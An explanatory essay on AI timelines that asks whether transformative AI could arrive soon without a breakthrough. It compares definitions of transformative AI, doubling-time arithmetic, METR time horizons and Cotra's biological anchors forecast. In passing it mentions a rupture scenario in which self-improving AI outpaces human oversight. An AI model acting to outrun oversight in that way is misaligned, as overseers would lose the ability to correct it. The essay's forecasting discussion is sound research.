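# The timing of transformative AI if current technology improves only incrementally

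## The question, and what counts as incremental improvement or a sharp jump

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, though some writers set the bar higher or lower. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Part of the disagreement comes from the intuition, almost obvious to many people, that AI's largest effects must be far away if today's technology only improves steadily, and that only a sudden breakthrough could bring them near.

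*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) calls the picture of history behind this intuition a "normal science" path. On that path, AI resembles electricity or computing. Capabilities rise with data, algorithms and computing power, and businesses and regulators adapt, often slowly but successfully in the end. The contrasting picture is a rupture, in which AI systems improve themselves in a feedback loop and oversight cannot keep up. People who think in terms of these two pictures will tend to assume that without a breakthrough, AI would take decades, as electricity did.

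But a technology can also improve quickly without a breakthrough. How far that applies to AI depends on what "incremental" means, which is easier to see once we know how developers improve AI systems now.

### How developers build and improve current systems

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers train a network on examples instead of writing out rules for it. A training algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, or "weights", when the network's output is wrong. Most leading models use the same network design, the transformer, which helps a model draw on the most relevant parts of its input.

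Training starts with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is mostly trained to predict the next piece of a text. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular skill at following requests.

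Post-training then prepares the base model for use. A central technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good result and weakens whatever led to a bad one. Sometimes people judge the results, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often do it by checking the answer or running tests on the program. The model can then practise on enormous numbers of problems without human grading.

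Developers can also spend more computing power on each answer. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, which helps most with hard problems in mathematics, coding and science. Finally, developers surround the model with software, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. An agent is a model that uses such tools to plan and carry out a task over many steps.

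Most earlier gains came from larger models and more pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models are used. Developers can do more of each next year without a fundamentally new idea.

### Method, trend and pace

A person who calls AI progress incremental may mean that developers keep the same methods and do more with them, rather than switching to a new one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, wants to switch from next-word prediction to systems that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. The person may instead mean that performance follows a smooth curve, so that each new model lands about where the earlier trend pointed, rather than breaking from the trend. A third possible meaning is that progress is slow and society has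 decades to adjust, rather than feeling the effects suddenly.

The terms are clearest if "incremental improvement" means progress on the same methods, and "sharp jump" means a gain in capability, over a short time, far above what the earlier trend predicted. Pace then needs to be described separately. These distinctions matter because recent AI progress includes several examples where method, trend and pace did not go together.

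One is Claude Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that after two years of very steady progress, Mythos delivered roughly six months' worth of gains in three months. Progress returned to its old rate over the next two months. Wiblin's preferred explanation is that Anthropic seems to have trained a much larger model from scratch, earlier than past trends in scale would have suggested. The model is rumoured to have perhaps five times as many parameters as the previous generation. If he is right, the same methods produced a break in the trend, and they will produce another whenever a company trains a new largest model. He admits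 that two data points two months apart cannot settle the matter.

Conversely, progress can follow a smooth curve even when it depends on new methods. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) presents a model that splits AI progress into two technologies, the base model and reasoning. On this account, base models improved exponentially until further scaling cost too much, then reasoning kept the overall curve rising, and exponential progress will end unless another breakthrough follows. The meaning of "no more breakthroughs" depends on how finely one counts methods. Someone who regards reasoning as a breakthrough will take the phrase to mean that progress soon slows, while someone who regards reasoning as reinforcement learning applied to the same networks will see one more increment and expect others like it.

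Fairly steady progress with familiar methods can also affect users suddenly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy was calling AI agents slop. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin could find no progress during those months on the supposed obstacles, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. He thinks more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had lowered the error rate per step enough for long tasks to work.

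A model's error rate per step can fall smoothly while its users see it go from usually failing at long projects to usually finishing them. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, errors are independent, and any error ruins the project. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such projects. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%.

This gives some support to an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which measure to graph. In late 2025, someone tracking benchmark averages would have reported rather different progress from someone tracking how often a programmer could hand over a whole project to AI.

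It is less clear how often a single error ruins a whole task outside software. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. If one error usually ruined a task, success would collapse as tasks got longer, and each new model would abruptly make a further band of tasks feasible. They found little sign of this. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the share of usable answers by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%, and newer models improved on short and long tasks by similar amounts. A language model had preselected the tasks as suitable for AI, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Still, this is about as smooth as any progress researchers have reported, and it is not slow. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, if the trend continues, leading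 models will do most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power or improvement in algorithms may slow.

### How a smooth curve can be fast

The research organisation METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. According to Wiblin, the horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two.

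More generally, if a quantity doubles every *d* months, the time it needs to grow from a starting value *H*₀ to a target *H* is

*d* × log₂(*H* / *H*₀).

In July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks of 12 to 24 hours. Going from 16 hours, or two working days, to a working year of 2,000 hours is a 125-fold increase, which is almost exactly seven doublings. Seven doublings take two years and four months if each takes four months, about four years if each takes seven months, and 21 years if each takes three years. All three curves are equally smooth and could come from the same methods. The doubling time accounts for nearly all of the difference between reaching 2,000 hours this decade and reaching it in the late 2040s.

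By the same formula, a target ten times higher adds only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the recent rate. So somebody who accepts the recent trend and still expects transformative AI to take decades has to think either that the doubling will slow down a great deal or that this quantity does not lead to transformative AI at all.

There are decent reasons for thinking the latter. METR's tests use clearly specified software tasks, and the humans in the comparison are new to the code, whereas a regular employee might need far less time. A 50% success rate is also too low. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that models at their 50% mark fail about a third of the tasks on every attempt. A model with a one-year time horizon would therefore not necessarily be able to replace an employee for that long.

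The field's vocabulary has blurred the difference between smooth and slow. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or in which AI greatly speeds up economic growth. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which is fast by ordinary standards. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects to the usage in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* and prefers "smooth" and "sharp". Raemon also weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be faster in calendar time, because AI would help to build better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff developers would not seriously apply AI to AI research until near the end.

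*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares gradual but fast AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart barely differ in height but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

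Progress of this kind would produce conflicting results on some of the proposed tests for telling normal progress from a rupture. Makrehchi offers five, including whether simple scaling models still predict performance and whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years. Progress with a four-month doubling time could be perfectly predictable but still too fast for these institutions to adapt.

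### Capability, deployment and transformation

The dates so far have been for when AI gains certain abilities. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which may come much later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, divides the process into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms and the public adopt it in widely used products and routines. Society begins to change measurably only after that, in productivity, employment, security or the balance of power between states.

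Two forecasts with very different dates can both be right if one is about what AI can do and the other is about its economic effect. Suppose a computer scientist predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. They contradict each other only if one of them also claims that the gap between ability and effect must be shorter than 15 years. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, so a 15-year gap would be short by comparison.

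Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will repeat the history of electricity, which brought factories little gain until they reorganised. A software company can deliver a new model to the whole world at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable systems might even help firms adopt them. But a count of users shows only that people have tried a product, and doesn't measure whether firms have reorganised to benefit from it.

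A jump at one stage therefore need not lead to a jump at the next. A company could make a sharp jump in private, and the economy could take 20 years to absorb it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that the last stage will be a series of transformative changes, as AI advances one area of science and technology after another, rather than a single large change when AGI arrives.

### What would make the intuition true or false

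The intuition is that a sharp jump would bring transformative AI sooner than steady progress would, and that steady progress would take decades. The first claim is true almost by definition if other things are equal, though Raemon's argument gives a reason to doubt that they would be. But the first claim does not establish the second, which requires an argument about doubling times, which abilities matter, and how long those abilities take to have effects.

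One such argument is that AGI requires a new founding idea which nobody has yet. The positions that Sarma and colleagues collect are instructive here:

| Position | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| Present methods suffice, with incremental improvements | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s |
| AGI needs targeted new ideas within deep learning | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Deep learning has fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
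| Technical progress may be fast, but adoption is slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

People who think transformative AI requires no breakthrough predict the earliest dates for it. Assuming that no breakthrough will happen implies a long wait only for those who think one is necessary.

The intuition could also be true because progress on present methods slows. Wiblin expects the AI industry to take a huge share of the world's new chips and memory by 2030, after which developers could no longer scale up training by diverting supply from phones and games. Skill at checkable tasks may also carry over poorly to work like running a business, where nobody can quickly tell success from failure. He finds almost no public evidence on how well it carries over. Even if capabilities keep rising in every area, firms and institutions may take decades to reorganise, as those who regard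 AI as a normal technology expect.

Transformative AI could arrive quickly without a sharp jump if doubling times stayed near their present length for several more years, the gains reached messy work, and adoption went much faster than it did with electricity. AI that speeds up AI research could also shorten the doubling time itself. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a self-sustaining acceleration could compress generations of progress into short periods, though in the near term this is more likely for narrow capabilities than for broad ones. Mathematics and computational chemistry might then advance quickly while messier fields moved slowly, and the date of an economy-wide transformation would still depend on the slower fields.

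## Definitions of transformative AI and what each would require

Slow fields can delay transformative AI only if its definition requires the transformation to reach them. Some definitions require AI that could replace most workers, others require AI that automates research, and the loosest require only a change as large as the one electricity brought. Improved versions of present systems might satisfy some of these definitions decades before others.

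### Karnofsky's definition by effects

The usual definition of transformative AI compares its effects with those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which gave the background to a plan to make the risks of AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving.

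Open Philanthropy says most people who encounter this definition think it describes a much smaller change than it does, partly because of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, the organisation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview about AI companies' safety plans that she sees a pretty good chance the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

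Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, meaning that developments in AI might have more or less "locked in" a transformation by then, even if the world had not yet changed. By 1810, similarly, the industrial revolution may have been certain to transform the world, although most of its effects came later. A prediction of transformative AI by 2036 could therefore be right in this sense even if ordinary life still looks familiar in 2040.

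"Comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a great deal to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative on this version if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- **Science:** AI can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- **Jobs:** AI can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
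- **AI-centred technology:** surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The jobs condition is the easiest to check. It refers to the tasks of 2016, so it doesn't change if people move into new occupations, and AI could meet it before any employer had dismissed anyone. The other two conditions depend on a transition that people might recognise only decades afterwards.

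Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects because he was comparing AI with other causes a philanthropist might fund, and he wanted to know how many people it would affect and how deeply. Whether a machine is conscious or has emotions does not settle this. Cotra made a similar point in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She said the definition let Open Philanthropy set aside arguments about whether an AI could have feelings or love, and whether it would be one program or many.

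Karnofsky's definition also allows for transformative AI that isn't AGI. His examples include systems that speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, but that lack many other human abilities.

Whether something happens "without AGI" depends on what people mean by AGI, and they now use the term loosely. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel whose members expected that within five years AI would be able to do everything the best human experts can do, yet that over the following ten years it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When she asked about the tension, they backed off and said that we kind of already have AGI. If AGI has to be able to do most economically valuable work, the jobs condition is almost a description of AGI. The conditions about science and AI-centred technology require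 less.

Present systems have come closest to meeting the science condition in fields that need no laboratory. *From AGI to ASI*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in June 2026, lists an AI-built proof from that year that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time when the equations include an external force. Further improvement on the same methods could plausibly extend this kind of ability to much of science. But as of December 2026, no AI has taken a major technology from the first idea to a working product unaided.

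The jobs condition is further from being met. Even on the preselected text tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested in 2026, about 40% of answers were unusable. Many jobs also require physical work. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that only around 34% of US job tasks can be done remotely, so even perfect software would leave most tasks to people unless robots also improved. Such software could still meet the wage version of the condition if desk work accounted for more than half of all wages, which is conceivable in rich countries but less likely worldwide.

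AI-centred technology would require the least general ability. In 2026, an OpenAI project used AI to find, confirm and draft patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, all of a type that lets an intruder gain more control over a computer. Systems with that skill may well change computer security permanently, but a transition like the industrial revolution would require far more.

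### Levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complain that people use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. One definition they examine mentions "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining how large a change is radical. Another covers everything between superintelligence and a narrow task that could be as modest as playing a video game. They find Karnofsky's definition more specific, but still unclear about what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Consultancies and governments were already announcing that AI was transforming business and daily life.

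Their own account begins with "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. An attempt to abolish electricity, for example, would probably kill huge numbers of people, because health care and trade depend on it. Irreversible changes can then be broader or narrower, and more or less extreme. From this they derive three levels:

| Level | Change required | Historical comparison | How AI might get there |
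|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one area, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of AI surveillance or drone swarms |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Larger language models, or systems that learn from recorded data to make decisions |
| Radically transformative | Change broad and extreme enough to radically alter measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks or automate much of science |

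Only the radical level matches what Karnofsky meant by "transformative AI". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use that term, without a qualifier, for the level of electricity, so the same forecast could come true under their definition decades before it did under his.

"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence", written before ChatGPT, suggests that AI could reach every level without fully human-level intelligence. The narrow level might require no technical progress, only wider use of the AI that already existed. For the level of electricity, the paper points to continued scaling of transformer language models, which is the kind of incremental improvement that followed. A key sign of that level would be a pervasive rise in productivity. Some gains so far have been very large. In 2026, a programmer used AI to translate Bun, a 500,000-line software project, into another programming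 language in under two weeks. But a pervasive rise would also include gains in hospitals, construction and schools, and this hasn't happened as of December 2026.

The levels also help clarify the dispute over whether AI is a "transformative" or a "normal" technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades. It describes electricity as both transformative and normal, so someone who predicts "transformative AI" and means a change like electricity agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the size of the change.

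This part of the dispute is about wording, but people also disagree about whether AI's effects will exceed those of electricity, and about whether it will take years or decades to reach that level. Paraphrases can also exaggerate the disagreement. For example, *From AGI to ASI* describes the normal-technology outcome as one in which AI's effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, which is a much weaker prediction than effects as large as electricity's.

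### AI that replaces remote workers, scientists or AI researchers

To estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, Cotra pictured a virtual professional, an AI that can do a human worker's remote work about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She told Filan she thought this would be enough to be transformative, though probably slightly more than necessary. The real system might be superhuman at some tasks, have gaps elsewhere and be somewhat less capable overall than a virtual professional.

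A virtual professional is close to AGI but does no physical work. Incremental improvement could produce one if progress on long software tasks carried over to other office work. But professionals are responsible for projects that last months and have goals nobody has fully written down. In July 2026, the longest software tasks that the best models could often complete would take a person about three working days, so current AI does not meet this definition.

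In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She had been imagining a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering, provided that this made AI progress many times faster. If human researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year. The AI developers would arrive first, because automating one field is easier than automating all of them, and the AI scientist would follow soon afterwards.

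Cotra listed her reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner roughly in order of importance, and the new bar came first. Together, after accounting for a few reasons that pointed the other way, they raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Part of this large change in a prominent forecast therefore came from a new view of what AI would need to do to be transformative, rather than from anything AI had done in the meantime.

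Of all the definitions, this one would be the easiest for improved versions of current technology to meet. AI research takes place largely on computers, produces code that can be tested automatically, and has a vast public record of earlier code for training. Cotra also concluded that the first transformative models would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability she had previously thought important and expensive to train. But the definition requires a "manyfold" speedup. AI that writes most of a laboratory's code does not meet it if experiments, computing power or human decisions still keep progress near its old pace. As of December 2026, no published measurement shows AI making AI progress many times faster.

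Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", as AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky doesn't think it would have to be AGI. It could be one system or a collection in which some AIs write papers, others look for errors in them and "manager" AIs assign the work. He thinks roughly modern methods could lead to PASTA, as companies build systems for separate purposes until some set of them covers everything that once required a human.

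He argues that this would be transformative because it would remove a bottleneck. New ideas currently depend on the number of human minds, which grows slowly. If AI could do all the research, better ideas would lead to more and cheaper AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Today's AI helps with innovation, but people still limit the whole process.

This definition has two problems. It does not specify how much faster science has to become, and if automation rose from 90% of research to 99% over many years, the rate of progress might never jump. Automating science may also not be enough to transform the economy. Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of AI, conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research and development would speed up such a transformation but might not cause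 one alone.

Some parts of science can be automated sooner than others, as mathematics in 2026 shows. *From AGI to ASI* reports that OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them written so that a computer could check every step. Drugs and new materials still have to be tested in physical experiments, and AI that automates only mathematics does not meet Karnofsky's definition.

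### A tenfold rise in economic growth

Cotra defined transformative AI quantitatively, as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. Output now doubles about every 25 years, and with transformative AI it would double every two and a half. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she says she chose the factor of ten because the industrial revolution had roughly that effect, raising growth from about 0.1% a year to about 1%.

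If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, the number of years it takes to double is

ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

At 3% this is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30% it is 0.693 / 0.262, or just over two and a half years. The gap soon becomes enormous, because growth compounds:

| Annual growth | Time to double | Output after ten years, starting from 1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.01 | Before the industrial revolution |
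| 1% | 70 years | 1.10 | After it |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 | Roughly the present |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 | The four-year doubling in Christiano's "slow takeoff" |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Ten times the present rate |

An economy growing at 3% would need 78 years to become ten times as large. At 30% it would need less than nine.

Economists often use a much less demanding definition. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity rises when people produce more with the same workers and equipment. If its historical average growth is 1% a year, the definition requires 3–5%. In the standard growth model, higher productivity also attracts investment, which in the long run adds about half as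 much again, so output per worker would grow by 4.5–7.5% a year and double in 10 to 16 years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but far below 30%.

Improved current technology could plausibly produce the growth rate in the economists' definition without AGI, if AI made a wide range of existing jobs more productive and firms reorganised around it. Growth of 30% a year would be harder to reach, because factories, power stations and housing would have to multiply nearly as fast as software. In Trammell and Korinek's review, the dependable route to such growth is the full automation of production, which goes beyond AGI and requires robotics. Cotra thinks that virtual professionals doing desk work throughout the economy would be enough. As of December 2026, no large economy is growing at close to 30% a year, and none has sustained productivity growth at three times its historical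 average because of AI.

A definition can also state a speed requirement in words. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, attributes to Karnofsky a definition that requires the transition to happen much faster than the earlier revolutions. His 2016 text contains no such condition. Under this requirement, an AI-driven change as large as the industrial revolution but just as slow would not count as transformative.

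### Whether the term is too vague to forecast

Critics object that nobody can forecast the year transformative AI will arrive without defining it. The comparison with the industrial revolution is a less precise standard than it may seem. The world economy grew almost threefold in the 80 years from 1760 to 1840. By economist Brad DeLong's estimates, it more than tripled in the 25 years from 1940 to 1965. If the amount of growth is what matters, the computer age has arguably met the standard already, and much of that growth required software.

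Even if growth passed a numerical threshold, such as a tenfold increase, people could still disagree about whether AI had caused it. A growth threshold also misses outcomes that many people would call transformative. For example, a government could use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent while the economy grew at 1% a year. That might meet Karnofsky's condition about AI-centred technology, but it would not meet Cotra's growth threshold.

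Karnofsky concedes much of this. He describes even his detailed definition as far from precise, and says it is meant to help people imagine how they might judge whether transformative AI had arrived. When Filan raised the lack of concreteness, Cotra agreed it was a drawback but thought the definition still isolated what she cared about. For forecasting, she used a proxy, the date when somebody could afford the computing power to train a single transformative model. That date could be too late if a group of specialised models transformed the economy first, or too early if developers lacked the data and training environments.

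I find this reply adequate as a defence of the concept, but it does not rescue bare forecasts.

 A prediction that "transformative AI will arrive by 2040" says little until the forecaster names a version and a test.

Sharper wording does not remove the disagreement, though. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI each estimated when it would be possible to automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, which correspond to about 2027, 2036 and 2063. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the subject. Vagueness can add to the spread, and in surveys of AI researchers two milestones that sound almost alike have drawn median dates decades apart, but it cannot explain the 36-year gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who were using the same definition.

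### One transformation or a series

All of these definitions treat transformative AI as a single event, but *From AGI to ASI* suggests that it may be better understood as a series of changes. The paper defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Developers might get there from AGI by scaling it up, finding new methods, combining many AIs into collectives or having AI improve AI. If progress continues along any of these paths, further breakthroughs will follow human-level AI. However, the paper also allows that progress may reach the limits of present methods by the end of the decade.

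One change in the series, which the paper calls "Cognitive Industrialization", could come even if the best models became no more capable. Work that today's AI can do only at great expense would become a cheap commodity. Each year, better hardware lowers the cost of computing by a factor of about 1.5, and more efficient software lowers the computing power needed for a given task by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost of a task at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten.

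This is perhaps the purest case of incremental transformation, since it needs neither a new idea nor a more capable model. But cheap AI would still leave some tasks to humans, and those tasks would become the bottleneck. In contests such as cyber-defence, an older model may be worthless however cheap it is. Companies might also use the extra computing power for research instead of serving customers. The paper describes some commoditisation as highly plausible, but how much it would change the economy depends on how much valuable work today's models can do.

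Some historical evidence supports the idea that transformation can come from a series of advances. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a scheme that divides the period since 1770 into five technological transformations, from coal and steam to computers and telecommunications. They find no consensus that any single technology has ever caused radical change on its own. AI may be more like a cluster of technologies than like the steam engine, because the same methods produce language systems, machine vision and robot control.

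These definitions leave open whether smaller transformations have to come before larger ones. Steam power spread through mines, factories and railways before it transformed society as a whole, whereas nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead directly to a broader transformation. A radical innovation could also have radical effects without smaller ones first. In that case, if AI has not raised productivity as much as electricity did by December 2026, that would be only weak evidence that a larger change is far away.

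## Whether present methods with more computing power are enough

In November 2016, Paul Christiano asked what would follow if researchers built AGI, a system that could do what people do, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI. Its developers would apply known techniques, such as training neural networks with reinforcement learning, using far more computing power.

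Christiano was writing about safety, and he wanted researchers to start working out how to control such a system, since they already knew roughly what it would look like. He gave prosaic AGI a probability of more than 10%. He pointed out that for 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036.

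He also thought that if powerful AI came soon, it was much more likely to be prosaic. Nobody can plan when a founding idea will be discovered, so if AGI arrives early, its developers probably didn't have to wait for one. This is nearly the opposite of the intuition that AGI will take a long time without a breakthrough.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Christiano offered no method for working out a date. Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as "biological anchors", assumed that known methods would work and estimated when somebody could afford enough computing power. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the forecast's numbers were still very much in flux.

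Cotra's forecast estimates how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, it would take to train a transformative model with the network designs and training algorithms of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

Cotra started from the human brain because it proves that a physical system can be generally intelligent. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, explains the calculation. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each fires about once a second and each firing counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, though estimates run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra assumed that an AI would be somewhat less efficient than a brain and would need ten times as many operations.

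Training takes vastly more computation than running the finished model. A network of this size would have about 10¹⁵ adjustable parameters, against 10¹¹ in GPT-3, and patterns from earlier training runs suggested that it would need

*H* × 10³⁰ FLOP,

where *H* is the "effective horizon" in seconds. The horizon is roughly how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For a slot machine it is one second, and for founding a company it might be ten years. If the horizon is about nine hours, *H* is roughly 30,000 and training takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

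Cotra didn't know the right horizon, so she used three ranges and added three estimates based on other analogies. Epoch AI gives these central values:

| Anchor | FLOP to train a transformative model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 35%, together with the longest horizon |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
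| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 35%, together with the shortest horizon |
| All computation by animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all of these estimates were too low. Some of them are very rough. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ living animals and by 10⁵ operations per animal per second, which assumes that the average animal performs about as many operations as a nematode worm. The human-lifetime estimate starts with a brain running for a billion seconds, which performs only about 10²⁴ operations, hardly more than GPT-3's training took. Cotra raised that figure a great deal, partly because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones and partly because AI needing so little computation should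 have appeared already.

Cotra then asked when someone could afford to train such a model. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so training the model with the nine-hour horizon would have cost 300 quadrillion dollars. She assumed that computing prices would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

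By 2045, prices would have halved ten times, and the computation needed would have too if it also halved every 2.5 years. Each would have fallen by a factor of 1,024, which together would cut the cost about a million-fold, to some $290 billion. Budgets would have hit their ceiling, which would be about $440 billion if the American economy grew by 3% a year, and that would be enough to pay for the model.

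Repeating this for every anchor, with a range of uncertainty around each, gives a probability for each year. Cotra's probabilities were about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra's forecast already assumed incremental improvement, with larger versions of the networks of 2020, steadily improving algorithms and no need for a new theory of intelligence. Karnofsky's summary for general readers described the assumed training method as crude trial and error. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because obstacles such as regulation would slow it, and understated the chance in the long run, because researchers would find more efficient methods than brute force. A new idea could therefore bring the date forward, but the median of about 2050 did not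 depend on one.

### The assumptions that proved too slow

In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI to about 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). The largest reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI, which now required only the automation of AI research. The errors in her original inputs became known later.

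The Astral Codex Ten retrospective draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing. She made a smaller mistake in leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a larger one in expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. As a result, effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

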